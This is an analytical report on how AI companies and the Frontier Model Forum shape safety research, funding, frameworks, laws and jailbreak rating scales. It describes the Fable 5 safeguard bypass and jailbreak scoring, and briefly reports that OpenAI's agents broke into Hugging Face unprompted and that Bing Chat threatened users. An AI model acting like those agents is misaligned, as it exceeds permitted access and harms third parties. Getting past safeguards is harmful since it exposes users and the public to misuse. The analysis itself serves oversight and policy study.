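Governments also pool money with companies. The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, leads the Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The project has £27 million available, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution is worth about $7.5 million (at about $1.35 to the pound), more than the AISF's entire second round. The project chose its first 60 grantees from over 800 applications, so at most 7.5% succeeded. The AI Security Institute also runs a Challenge Fund, which offers smaller grants of £50,000 to £200,000.

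A single company can match the AISF's funding without industry partners. In December 2023, two months after the AISF's launch, OpenAI, with support from Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than humans.

| Programme | Main payers | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and philanthropists | Over $9.2 million | Awards in two rounds, 2024–2025 |
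| Foresight Institute | Philanthropists | $4.5–5.5 million | Awards per year |
| Founders Pledge | Philanthropists | Over $1 million | Awards in the first half of 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | Philanthropists | About $40 million | Planned spending |
| Alignment Project | British government, companies and philanthropists | £27 million | Total available |
| OpenAI's 2023 grants | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Amount announced |

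These amounts cannot simply be added up or ranked, because they include both promises and awards, and cover either a single year or a programme's whole life. Founders Pledge counts any project on frontier AI risk, while the Alignment Project funds a narrower kind of technical work. Adding OpenAI's total giving to the Alignment Project's £27 million would count £5.6 million twice. The cash figures also exclude computing power and free access to models, which can be worth more to a researcher than a small grant.

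Developers' own spending on safety is even harder to compare. The large developers do not publish a figure, and any figure would depend on what counts as safety, because work that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. OpenAI came closest to a public commitment in July 2023, when it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling highly capable AI. It disbanded the responsible team less than a year later. The promise covered computing power for use inside the company, so even an accurate account of it would reveal little about how much independent researchers receive.

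### Independence after the takeover

Before Meridian closed, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described the fund as "administered independently". The current page says that the Forum, whose board consists of its members' staff, manages the fund directly. A researcher who wants a grant from the fund to show that a member's model is dangerous now has to apply to that member's industry association.

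The case for the new arrangement rests on expertise. The AI Safety Fund said in a notice, reproduced on a third-party copy of its website, that the FMF's close connection to developers gave it "unique value" and would let it match research to emerging safety priorities. This argument is reasonable because developers often learn about a new capability months before anyone else, and a funder without that knowledge may pay for a test that is already obsolete. But the same connection lets the companies steer money away from questions they don't want studied. Studies in other industries have found that sponsorship can bias results, and the choice of questions is even harder for outsiders to check.

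It is also unclear how much the takeover changed the second round. Applicants submitted their proposals while Meridian was still in charge, but the FMF made the final awards. The December announcement cites "a rigorous review process" without naming the reviewers or explaining what role, if any, member companies had. If Meridian's evaluators had already ranked the proposals, the FMF may have done little more than sign the agreements. But it may instead have restarted the review, in which case the member companies' own association chose the recipients.

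The results so far give critics little support. The VCT showed models from two of the fund's backers outscoring expert virologists, which was inconvenient for those companies. But evidence that frontier models are dangerously capable can also help their developers by advertising the models' abilities and supporting restrictions on open-weight rivals. Both benchmarks date from Meridian's time, so they cannot show how the fund operates under the FMF. The work of the 11 newer grantees will be a better test, particularly if one of them finds a serious flaw in a member's model.

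### The Health Effects Institute

American vehicle makers faced a similar problem with research on exhaust fumes. Regulators distrusted studies that the industry paid for, and the industry distrusted studies by regulators. In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically provides half of the institute's core funding, and the vehicle industry the other half.

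Neither funder picks the studies or edits the results. An independent board governs the institute, and a research committee of scientists selects and supervises projects. A separate review committee, whose members had no part in choosing or supervising the project, assesses each team's final report. The institute publishes the report with the committee's commentary, whether or not the findings suit the funders. It does not recommend regulations, so neither side can pay it to argue for their position.

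This design passed a hard test after the EPA tightened its limits on fine particles in the air in 1997. The agency had relied partly on two large studies that linked the particles to early deaths, and industry groups questioned the studies and demanded the underlying data. The institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings, which supported stricter limits, even though vehicle makers had helped to pay for the work.

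The AISF lacks the two features that did most to keep the institute impartial. The first is a funder whose interests oppose the industry's. The EPA and the vehicle makers would each notice if the institute favoured the other, whereas all four of the AISF's corporate funders sell AI models. Its philanthropic funders could provide some of the same check as the EPA, but they have no regulatory powers and two of them have invested in an AI developer. The second is a standing committee that reviews finished work. The AISF instead asked applicants to arrange their own feedback from other researchers.

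If a fund with less than $3 million left copied the institute, two committees and a permanent staff would take a large share of the money, and an extra stage of review would slow down research that already risks being out of date. The institute's design also does not remove every kind of influence, because its two funders contribute to its research plans and either could reduce its budget.

Some parts would be easy, such as naming the reviewers and keeping employees of member companies out of the final selection. The FMF has already given up some control over its laboratory study with Sentinel Bio. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts must review the results, and its review determines whether and when they are published. The board is mainly meant to stop dangerous information from spreading, but it also takes the decision away from the companies that paid for the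 study. The FMF's announcement of the 2025 grants describes no such arrangement for the 11 new projects.

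## How industry money and access shape what is studied

The Health Effects Institute excludes its funders from choosing and reviewing studies because a funder can bias research without falsifying anything. An AI company can fund research on some questions and ignore others. It can decide who gets access to its models and computing power, hire or co-author papers with people who might otherwise criticise it, and publish only some of what it learns.

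An association can strengthen these kinds of influence by giving several companies the same research agenda, the same terms of access or a neutral name to give money under. It can also weaken them, for example by funding work that no member would pay for alone.

### Choosing the questions

The safety research that AI companies publish is concentrated in a few subjects. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorised 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and 11% were about tests for dangerous capabilities. None were about the safety of interacting AI systems or ways to control a model that might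 be working against its developer.

Commercial incentives probably explain some of this. Human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful as well as less offensive, so even a company indifferent to safety would pay for it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to study interacting AI systems, systems that are safe by design, or "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them). They seem to have been too pessimistic about model organisms, because Anthropic has since published several studies of them.

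The AI Safety Fund has filled part of the gap in research on groups of AI agents, which was the subject of two of its 11 grants in 2025. An association is well placed to fund this work because the agents will often come from different companies, and no single developer gains enough from the research to pay for all of it. But a pooled fund can also narrow a field, because a subject it leaves out, such as the companies' own conduct, misses out on funding from several companies at once.

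*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined research on harms from AI products already in use. It searched the titles and abstracts of 9,439 generative AI papers by five companies and six American universities for high-risk subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered any of these. The universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies overall, but almost seven times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). On factual and coding errors, the universities published 28 papers and the companies 24. This pattern fits a commercial explanation, because errors annoy paying customers, while misinformation mostly harms other people.

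Strauss and colleagues accuse companies of severely neglecting the risks of deployed AI, but by their measure universities neglect these risks almost as much, with 6% of university papers addressing them. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general than universities did (16% versus 12%).

### Controlling access

Developers can see how people use their models, which safety incidents occur and how the models score on internal tests. Outside researchers usually see only what a paying customer sees. Some get more through partnerships, but according to Strauss and colleagues, these typically restrict access tightly and let the company approve publications. Universities cannot easily build their own frontier models. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), US federal funding for non-defence academic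 research on AI was $1.5 billion, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. Open-weight models partly solve the access problem, because researchers can study them without anyone's permission.

A researcher who depends on a company for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Social media researchers have long relied on the platforms for data, and their field gives some idea of the consequences. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recently enough that the journal required disclosure. Only 20% of the articles disclosed a link anywhere in the text.

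These ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have been directing attention towards users and away from their products, or researchers who already preferred to study users may have found it easier to get company support. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In October 2026, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence warned about companies choosing which researchers interpret their models' output, according to *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026). The group feared that this would push mathematicians towards the companies' priorities. OpenAI announced on October 26 that its outside working groups would control their own conclusions, but a company can still influence a field by choosing whom to invite and which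 results to give them.

An association could make researchers' access to AI models fairer or less fair. If the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) ran a single application process for all six members' models, a company would find it harder to exclude a critic on its own. But a researcher whom the FMF rejected would lose access to the models of six companies instead of one. The FMF's existing information-sharing agreement gives independent researchers no rights.

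### Hiring and co-authorship

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known study of academics' ties to technology companies, checked the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Large technology companies had directly funded 52% of the professors whose funding could be determined. Including past jobs and funding for graduate study raised the figure to 84%. By this broader count, 32 of the 33 professors who had written on AI ethics had ties to these companies.

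These percentages leave out the many professors whose CVs gave too little information. If none of these professors had received company money, the 52% would fall to 29%. The broader measure also counts internships from decades ago. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that repeated contact with a company's way of thinking can influence people without their noticing, and did not accuse individual professors of dishonesty.

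More recent studies count papers instead of people. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Their results differ widely because they measured different ties to industry.

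| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Abdalla and Abdalla | Professors directly funded by a large technology company, where funding was known | 52% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Social media articles with a recent company tie among the authors | 49% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language-processing papers with a company-affiliated author, 2000–2024 | 28% |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | AI conference papers that acknowledged company funding, 2018–2022 | 10% |

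The share of language-processing papers with a company-affiliated author peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above one third in 2024. Company staff alone wrote fewer than 3% of the papers, so nearly all papers with a company-affiliated author also involved academics or other outsiders. The ACL, the field's main research association, did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

Still, *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academics and company researchers coauthor AI papers far less often than they would if authors teamed up at random. This is compatible with the language-processing figures, because a third of papers can have a company author even if most researchers prefer to work within their own sector.

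Companies may not need ties to most researchers to influence a field. In the social media study, a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. About a third of the academic editors who handled the articles also had company ties, compared with 21% of authors. A small group of well-connected people can therefore affect which research gets published, and an association is likely to invite these same people onto its advisory committees.

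Associations also make financial ties between companies and research harder to see. An acknowledgment of the AI Safety Fund doesn't show readers that Google and OpenAI helped pay for the work. Gnewuch and colleagues counted a funder as industry only if it was neither public nor non-profit, so their method could miss a grant from the FMF, which is a non-profit. The simple remedy is for grantees to name the companies that finance the fund.

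Critics can lend an association credibility by joining it. Abdalla and Abdalla report that the human rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI after concluding that it had not changed its corporate members' attitudes. Other participants had complained that the non-profit members had no power and mainly made the partnership look legitimate.

### Holding back results

Companies may withhold safety research because it could help competitors, since many safety techniques also make a model more capable, or because it could show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Selective publication is therefore hard to detect, since outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a result to avoid embarrassment or to protect the public.

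Google DeepMind's published output on generative AI fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that it held back work for competitive reasons, but also that it had changed from a research laboratory to a product maker. There is more direct evidence that Google itself interfered with research. According to leaked documents cited by Abdalla and Abdalla, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff about papers on certain subjects.

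Some events never lead to a paper. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that occasionally threatened its users. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing what had caused it. They also point out that lawyers advise companies to avoid written records of dangers because those records could help someone who sues them.

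An association can make this secrecy more respectable. A company that reports a flaw to its rivals through the FMF can truthfully say that it shared the information, even if the public never hears of it. But an association could also lead its members to publish more bad results. A developer that reveals a poor test result by itself gives its rivals an advantage. That would matter less if all six members published results from the same test on the same day.

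### Sponsorship bias in medicine and nutrition

The strongest evidence that funding affects findings comes from drug research, where thousands of trials with different sponsors have addressed similar questions. A 2012 review by Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence, combined 48 studies and found that industry-funded research was 32% more likely to report a positive outcome, according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. The 2017 update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and had similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

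Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, concluded that standard checks for poor methods could not explain the bias toward sponsors' products. A company can get a flattering result from a well-run trial by choosing a question that favors its drug, or by reporting only the measures on which the drug did well. The conclusions of sponsored studies were 17% less likely to agree with their own results than those of non-sponsored studies, although only six papers tested this.

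Companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, which may explain part of the difference without any bias in the trials. The effect also varies by field. In surgery, five of 11 studies found a link between sponsorship and positive results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the highly cited trials that industry alone funded and 80% of those with mixed funding. That comparison included no trials without industry money.

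The gap was larger in research on soft drinks, juice and milk. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes a study in which none of the 16 experiments that manufacturers alone had paid for had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others.

Applying any of these percentages to AI would be a mistake, because safety researchers rarely repeat the same experiment on the same model under different sponsors, and it is often unclear which result a sponsor would prefer. A drug company wants its drug to work, but an AI developer can gain or lose from a finding that its model is dangerously capable.

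### The tobacco companies' research council

The closest and most notorious historical parallel to a pooled research fund is the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies and the public relations executive John W. Hill set it up in 1954, as evidence grew that smoking causes lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded the company heads to create doubt by funding science instead of shunning it.

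The council had distinguished scientific advisers, and by 1986 it claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research that produced nearly 2,600 papers. But most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who controlled the grants, often lawyers, refused proposals that accepted smoking was dangerous. They looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets. Much of the science was sound, and the companies valued it partly because they could point to it. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

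The council had learned from another industry association. In 1954, it hired the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. Government scientists invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a safer cigarette because the companies knew more about the product. A legal settlement dissolved the council in 1998, and in 2006 a federal judge barred American tobacco companies from re-creating it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

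The AI Safety Fund (AISF) is structured like the council. In both cases, rival companies that knew more about their products than officials did pooled money for outside scientists, who gave the effort credibility. The council's history shows that good scientists and sound papers do not prove that a fund is impartial, because it may influence research through the questions it doesn't fund.

The biggest difference between the two is that the tobacco council avoided research on the dangers of tobacco, while the AISF was set up to fund research on the dangers of AI. The AISF paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, on which its funders' models outscored experts. Developers also publish unfavourable findings themselves. Anthropic has reported that criminals used Claude to commit recruitment fraud and develop malware, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Abdalla and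 Abdalla add that technology companies have, on most accounts, done more good than harm, and that tobacco's harm is much easier to demonstrate. They also acknowledge that litigation revealed the tobacco companies' motives, while no lawsuits had uncovered comparable documents from technology companies.

If AI companies bias research on AI's dangers, they probably do so by favouring some dangers over others. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons concerns what a malicious user might do, whereas studying whether chatbots are addictive concerns the company's own business. The AISF has funded several projects on biological weapons and apparently none on addiction.

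### Evidence as a condition for regulation

These biases matter for policy when legislators want proof of harm before they act. Casper and colleagues argue that companies benefit from gaps in the evidence under this standard. The industry controls much of the relevant information, some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. The researchers compare calls for "evidence-based AI policy" with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' earlier demands for more research.

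They propose treating two kinds of rule differently. They argue that weak evidence can justify delaying rules that limit what developers may build or sell, but is a reason to adopt rules that produce information, such as model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. They list 15 such measures and say that large developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome. One objection is that this information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that it would do so only by persuading legislators, which is the purpose of evidence.

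In 2024 Bommasani and 16 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which asked for strong evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues also say that five of the 17 had company positions that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the article gained a note saying that several authors had other affiliations, but it did not name them.

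The omission was a failing because readers could not judge the authors' interests from the article. The omission does not show that the argument was wrong or that the companies had any part in it, and no industry association was involved. The two sides also agree more than the accusation suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors had called for incident reporting and monitoring, and many of them argued in a 2025 *Science* article that policy should help generate evidence.

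Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat biased evidence as a sign that AI is more dangerous than it looks. Strauss and colleagues think companies pay too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to everyday harms. If they are right, the published evidence could exaggerate some risks while understating others.

### The case for developers' involvement

Much research on frontier models would not exist without developers' money and access. Even Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets. An academic who refuses all contact with developers avoids a conflict of interest, but may have to study an older model or guess how people use the current one.

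Companies also employ many of the best researchers. Training models on human feedback began as a safety technique and now helps make chatbots behave acceptably. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with specialists in AI safety and ethics, some of whom doubted that company research is neutral. But one participant also noted a prejudice against universities, which many people in AI safety believe have produced little of the field's good work.

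*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that competition could push developers to release models before their safeguards are ready, and proposes that they cooperate on safety research to reduce this pressure. When companies share the cost of a safeguard, none of them falls behind the others by paying for it alone.

Companies don't have to be the ones who decide which researchers get access. Strauss and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk systems supply privacy-protected records of how their models behave in use. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would need some legal protection, since the records might help people sue them. An association could run the technical side of such a system, provided someone other than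 its members approved the researchers.

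## Shared definitions, frameworks and tests

A legislature that wants to regulate frontier models must define dangerous capabilities, failed safeguards and adequate tests. Developers usually have to define these before legislators do. An association can collect its members' definitions and methods in a technical document. Other companies adopt them, officials cite them, and a law may then require something similar without anyone lobbying for a bill.

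Similar wording is poor evidence that a law borrowed from an industry paper, because both may draw on an older source or describe the same problem in the obvious way. Citations between the two documents, or legislators' statements about where they got an idea, are better evidence.

### From company policies to law

Frontier safety frameworks have advanced furthest in this process. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped to develop the idea, so it did not come only from industry.

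Days after Google DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies, including all six members of the FMF, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework stating when a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that point. Three of the companies already had such policies, so the commitments extended an existing practice to the rest. It is less clear how much of the wording came from the companies and how much from the British and South Korean governments, which announced the agreement.

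The FMF then filled in the details. It published briefs on the components of a framework in November 2024 and on thresholds in February 2025, followed by five technical reports. One of these, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), cites the Seoul commitments by name. It lists the core steps of a framework:

- identify the key risks
- set capability thresholds that trigger closer scrutiny or more safeguards
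- test whether a model has reached them
- add safeguards if the model could otherwise enable serious harm

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) drafts these documents with its members and, on some subjects, with outsiders. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), for example, came out of discussions among member firms and the wider biosafety community. A report on capability assessments is meant to give a field-wide view, but it explains that "developer practices" mainly means the practices of FMF members. An official who overlooks that explanation could mistake the practices of six American companies for a consensus across the field.

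Definitions also pass from governments to industry. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published its own brief on the meaning of red teaming six days before President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined the term. The FMF's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, instead quotes the government's version, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", in almost the same words as the order.

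California made frameworks a legal requirement with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 after a long fight over AI safety bills. The law applies mainly to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, security and internal governance. Violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each.

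The law's findings state that major developers had already made publishing such frameworks a voluntary best practice, but that their reporting was inconsistent. The findings do not name the FMF, so the overlap between the law and the FMF's list of components does not establish that the law drew on that list. The law also requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". The FMF's reports are obvious candidates, because few other bodies can claim to speak for several frontier developers. Future FMF papers could therefore affect what counts as a good framework in California without any change to the law.

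California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by a fixed amount of computation, while the industry's FMF defines one by comparing it with other models. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns.

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI with comments from developers and others, and it was published in July 2025. Its safety chapter asks developers of the most capable models to adopt a framework with risk tiers, tests and safeguards. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The framework requirement closely resembles earlier company policies, and the companies had a chance to press for it, but this does not show which passages they influenced.

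The code's list of risks suggests its drafters made some choices of their own. The FMF's report on capability assessments concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and autonomous AI research, and notes that some developers also test for deception and loss of control. The code also covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it adds harmful manipulation of people, which is closer to the companies' ordinary business.

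Developers can now copy the legal text back into their own policies. METR (2025) published a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, which anyone may use without permission. It is based mainly on the code's safety chapter and partly on a comparison of existing company policies. A framework that a new developer publishes in 2027 may therefore resemble Anthropic's, even if the two companies never spoke, because both share content with the same public document.

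| Link | Documented | Only a resemblance or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies to Seoul commitments | Three signatories already had frameworks | Who supplied the wording |
| Seoul commitments to FMF reports | The FMF cites the commitments | – |
| Company policies to SB 53 | The law's findings mention developers' voluntary frameworks | Overlap with the FMF's list of components |
| Company policies to the EU code | Developers commented on drafts | Similar thresholds and safeguards |
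| EU code to METR's sample | METR names the code as its main source | – |

A framework can spread widely without being demanding. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded companies' published policies against criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored only 54%. Some of the shortfall comes from the choice of criteria, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop methods that AI companies lack. But the gap between 18% and 54% shows that most companies had not adopted practices their rivals were already using.

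SB 53 only partly fixes this. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, but the company chooses most of the thresholds, so it can keep its enforceable commitments minimal. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Frameworks call for developers to keep their safeguards adequate, but they do not establish how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about this in June 2026.

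Anthropic's Mythos models are known for finding software vulnerabilities, and Claude Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for general release. According to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, the Commerce Department and its AI testing centre, CAISI, reportedly examined the model before release and did not tell Anthropic to hold it back. Soon afterwards, Amazon's researchers got the model to disclose flaws in some software code. Amazon told Anthropic about the findings, which an independent security expert thought were not a big deal. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised them on a call with administration officials, who were alarmed.

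The government restricted exports of Fable and Mythos, and Fable was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Techzine agreed with Anthropic in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted that it knew little about the specifics.

A common severity scale might have narrowed the argument but could not have resolved all of it. A week after the withdrawal, Transformer still could not tell whether the government was acting out of concern for national security, dislike of Anthropic or both. The government may also have reasonably worried that if researchers could get past the safeguards days after launch, others might later do so with worse results, however harmless the first case was. A severity score for the first case would not measure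 that risk.

Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the FMF, and had agreed more than a year earlier to share information about weaknesses in their models. Amazon told Anthropic first about what it had found, whether or not it did so under that agreement. The trouble arose because there was no agreed way to judge the finding. While Fable was still offline, Politico reported that Anthropic and the White House were developing common benchmarks for jailbreaks, covering how far a technique got past the safeguards, what capabilities it exposed and what its practical consequences were.

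### How the jailbreak scales work

Anthropic published its own draft scale when it restored Fable, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported on July 3. The scale has five levels, from informational to critical, and adds up scores for four factors:

- how much the jailbreak gives attackers beyond their existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
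- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily attackers can obtain it

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise (for example, if the problem has no quick fix) but not lower.

Anthropic illustrated the first factor with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

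The FMF released its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats in November. It uses nearly the same four factors, under the names capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Assessors score each factor from 0 to 3 and combine the results into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, according to Tom's Hardware.

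Tom's Hardware found the two scales strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write the second. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* makes Anthropic's involvement fairly clear. In it, Anthropic's head of public affairs thanks the security experts "across member companies who put this together", and Google DeepMind and Amazon both mention contributing. However, the announcement does not credit Anthropic's draft as the starting point. The four factors are also natural choices for security specialists, since existing systems for rating software flaws consider similar ones.

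The example below uses invented scores for an imaginary jailbreak.

| Category | A score of 0 | A score of 3 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than tools already available | Similar to the model without safeguards | 2 |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Experts must guide the model | A novice can use it with little effort | 2 |
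| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1 |

Severity and likelihood each score 3, for a total of 6 out of 12, which suggests a rating near the middle of the scale. If someone then publishes the technique, ease of discovery rises from 1 to 3 and the total rises to 8, so the developer should treat the problem as more urgent.

A year later, another company releases a model that can do the same things with no safeguards. Capability gain falls from 2 to 0, which returns the total to its original 6. The ceiling now matters more than the total, because the jailbreak no longer gives an attacker anything new. The FMF stresses that a zero does not mean the jailbreak is harmless, and that a company should still handle it under its usual policies.

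This moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to fix first. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a co-author found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of requests, in two of four frontier models. A security team facing that many reports should start with the jailbreaks that help attackers most. But the baseline also lets one developer's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks in other developers' models. If all developers became equally careless, jailbreaks would get low ratings even though attackers could do more than before.

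The scale would probably have favoured Anthropic in the Fable dispute, because the capability gain was close to zero if other available models really could find the same flaws. A regulator who cared more about whether a developer's safeguards worked as promised would want a different measure. The scale also covers only the capabilities a person gains by defeating a safeguard. It would not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents attacked the company without anyone instructing them to.

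The FMF plans to test whether different assessors using version 1.0 give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether those ratings reflect real differences in risk. Assessors may struggle to agree on capability gain, since rating it requires knowing what every other tool can do. Developers also have a reason to score jailbreaks of their own models low, and outside researchers who want credit for a discovery have a reason to score them high.

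Anyone can comment until December 21, 2026, and the FMF will review the comments in consultation with its members. All six members except Meta supplied statements for the launch. The missing statement may mean nothing, but a scale meant to work across companies also needs the support of those that did not help promote it.

### Information that stays among members

A shared scale would also make the FMF's private reports more useful, since a warning from one company would mean the same thing to another. Members exchange these reports under their March 2025 information-sharing agreement, within the limits competition law sets on sharing information between rivals.

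The FMF released a progress report on the arrangement on February 16, 2026. It published a brief on adversarial distillation a week later and another on information sharing and incident reporting in May. In June, Meserole raised both subjects in Congress. This sequence is consistent with private warnings becoming public recommendations, but it does not prove that any particular warning led to the briefs. The members may have been worried about distillation long before they had a formal way to discuss it.

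California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. A private channel between member companies can carry technical details that would help attackers if they became public, and companies may be franker with others who face the same problem. But a regulator that relied on this channel would learn only what the members chose to pass on. The two kinds of reporting serve different purposes, so a developer's participation in private sharing is a weak argument for excusing it from mandatory reporting.

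### AILuminate and Appia

The benchmark consortium MLCommons compares whole models instead of individual jailbreaks. Its AILuminate benchmark gives a model a large set of prompts about various hazards and grades how safe its answers are. A newer version repeats the test with jailbreaks. The difference between the two results, which MLCommons calls the Resilience Gap, shows how much less safe a model becomes under attack.

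All 39 models in the trial version, v0.5, did worse under attack than in the ordinary test. Their safety scores fell by an average of 19.81%, and 35 of them received a lower grade. Five models that accept images as well as text lost an average of 25.27%. A developer that advertises only its ordinary safety grade therefore leaves out a weakness that a buyer would want to know about.

The results depend on another AI model, which classifies each answer as breaking the rules or not. According to MLCommons, this evaluator has a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. If those are the shares of bad answers it misses and of good answers it wrongly flags, a model that gives 10 bad answers out of 100 would have about 35 flagged, of which 8 would be bad and 27 good. A model that gives 20 bad answers would have about 40 flagged, so its score would look only slightly worse even though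 it gives twice as many bad answers.

The same judge scores both the ordinary and the jailbreak tests, so its errors probably make the Resilience Gap look smaller than it is, unless answers to jailbreaks are harder to judge. The benchmark is therefore better at showing that safeguards weaken under attack than at measuring exactly how unsafe a model is. A law that set a pass mark on such a test would give these errors legal consequences. MLCommons labelled the benchmark version 0.5, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished regulatory tool.

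The Linux Foundation's Appia Foundation works on specifications for AI assurance, the gathering of evidence that a system meets the claims people make about it. An assurance specification can go beyond a benchmark score by setting out what evidence an assessor should see and how to check it. This could matter for the White House accord of September 2026, whose signatories promised outside reviews, because auditors need something to audit against. If they adopted an industry consortium's specification, the consortium would influence what an audit could find. A shared specification would also mean that auditors didn't each have to invent a method and developers couldn't choose the easiest one.

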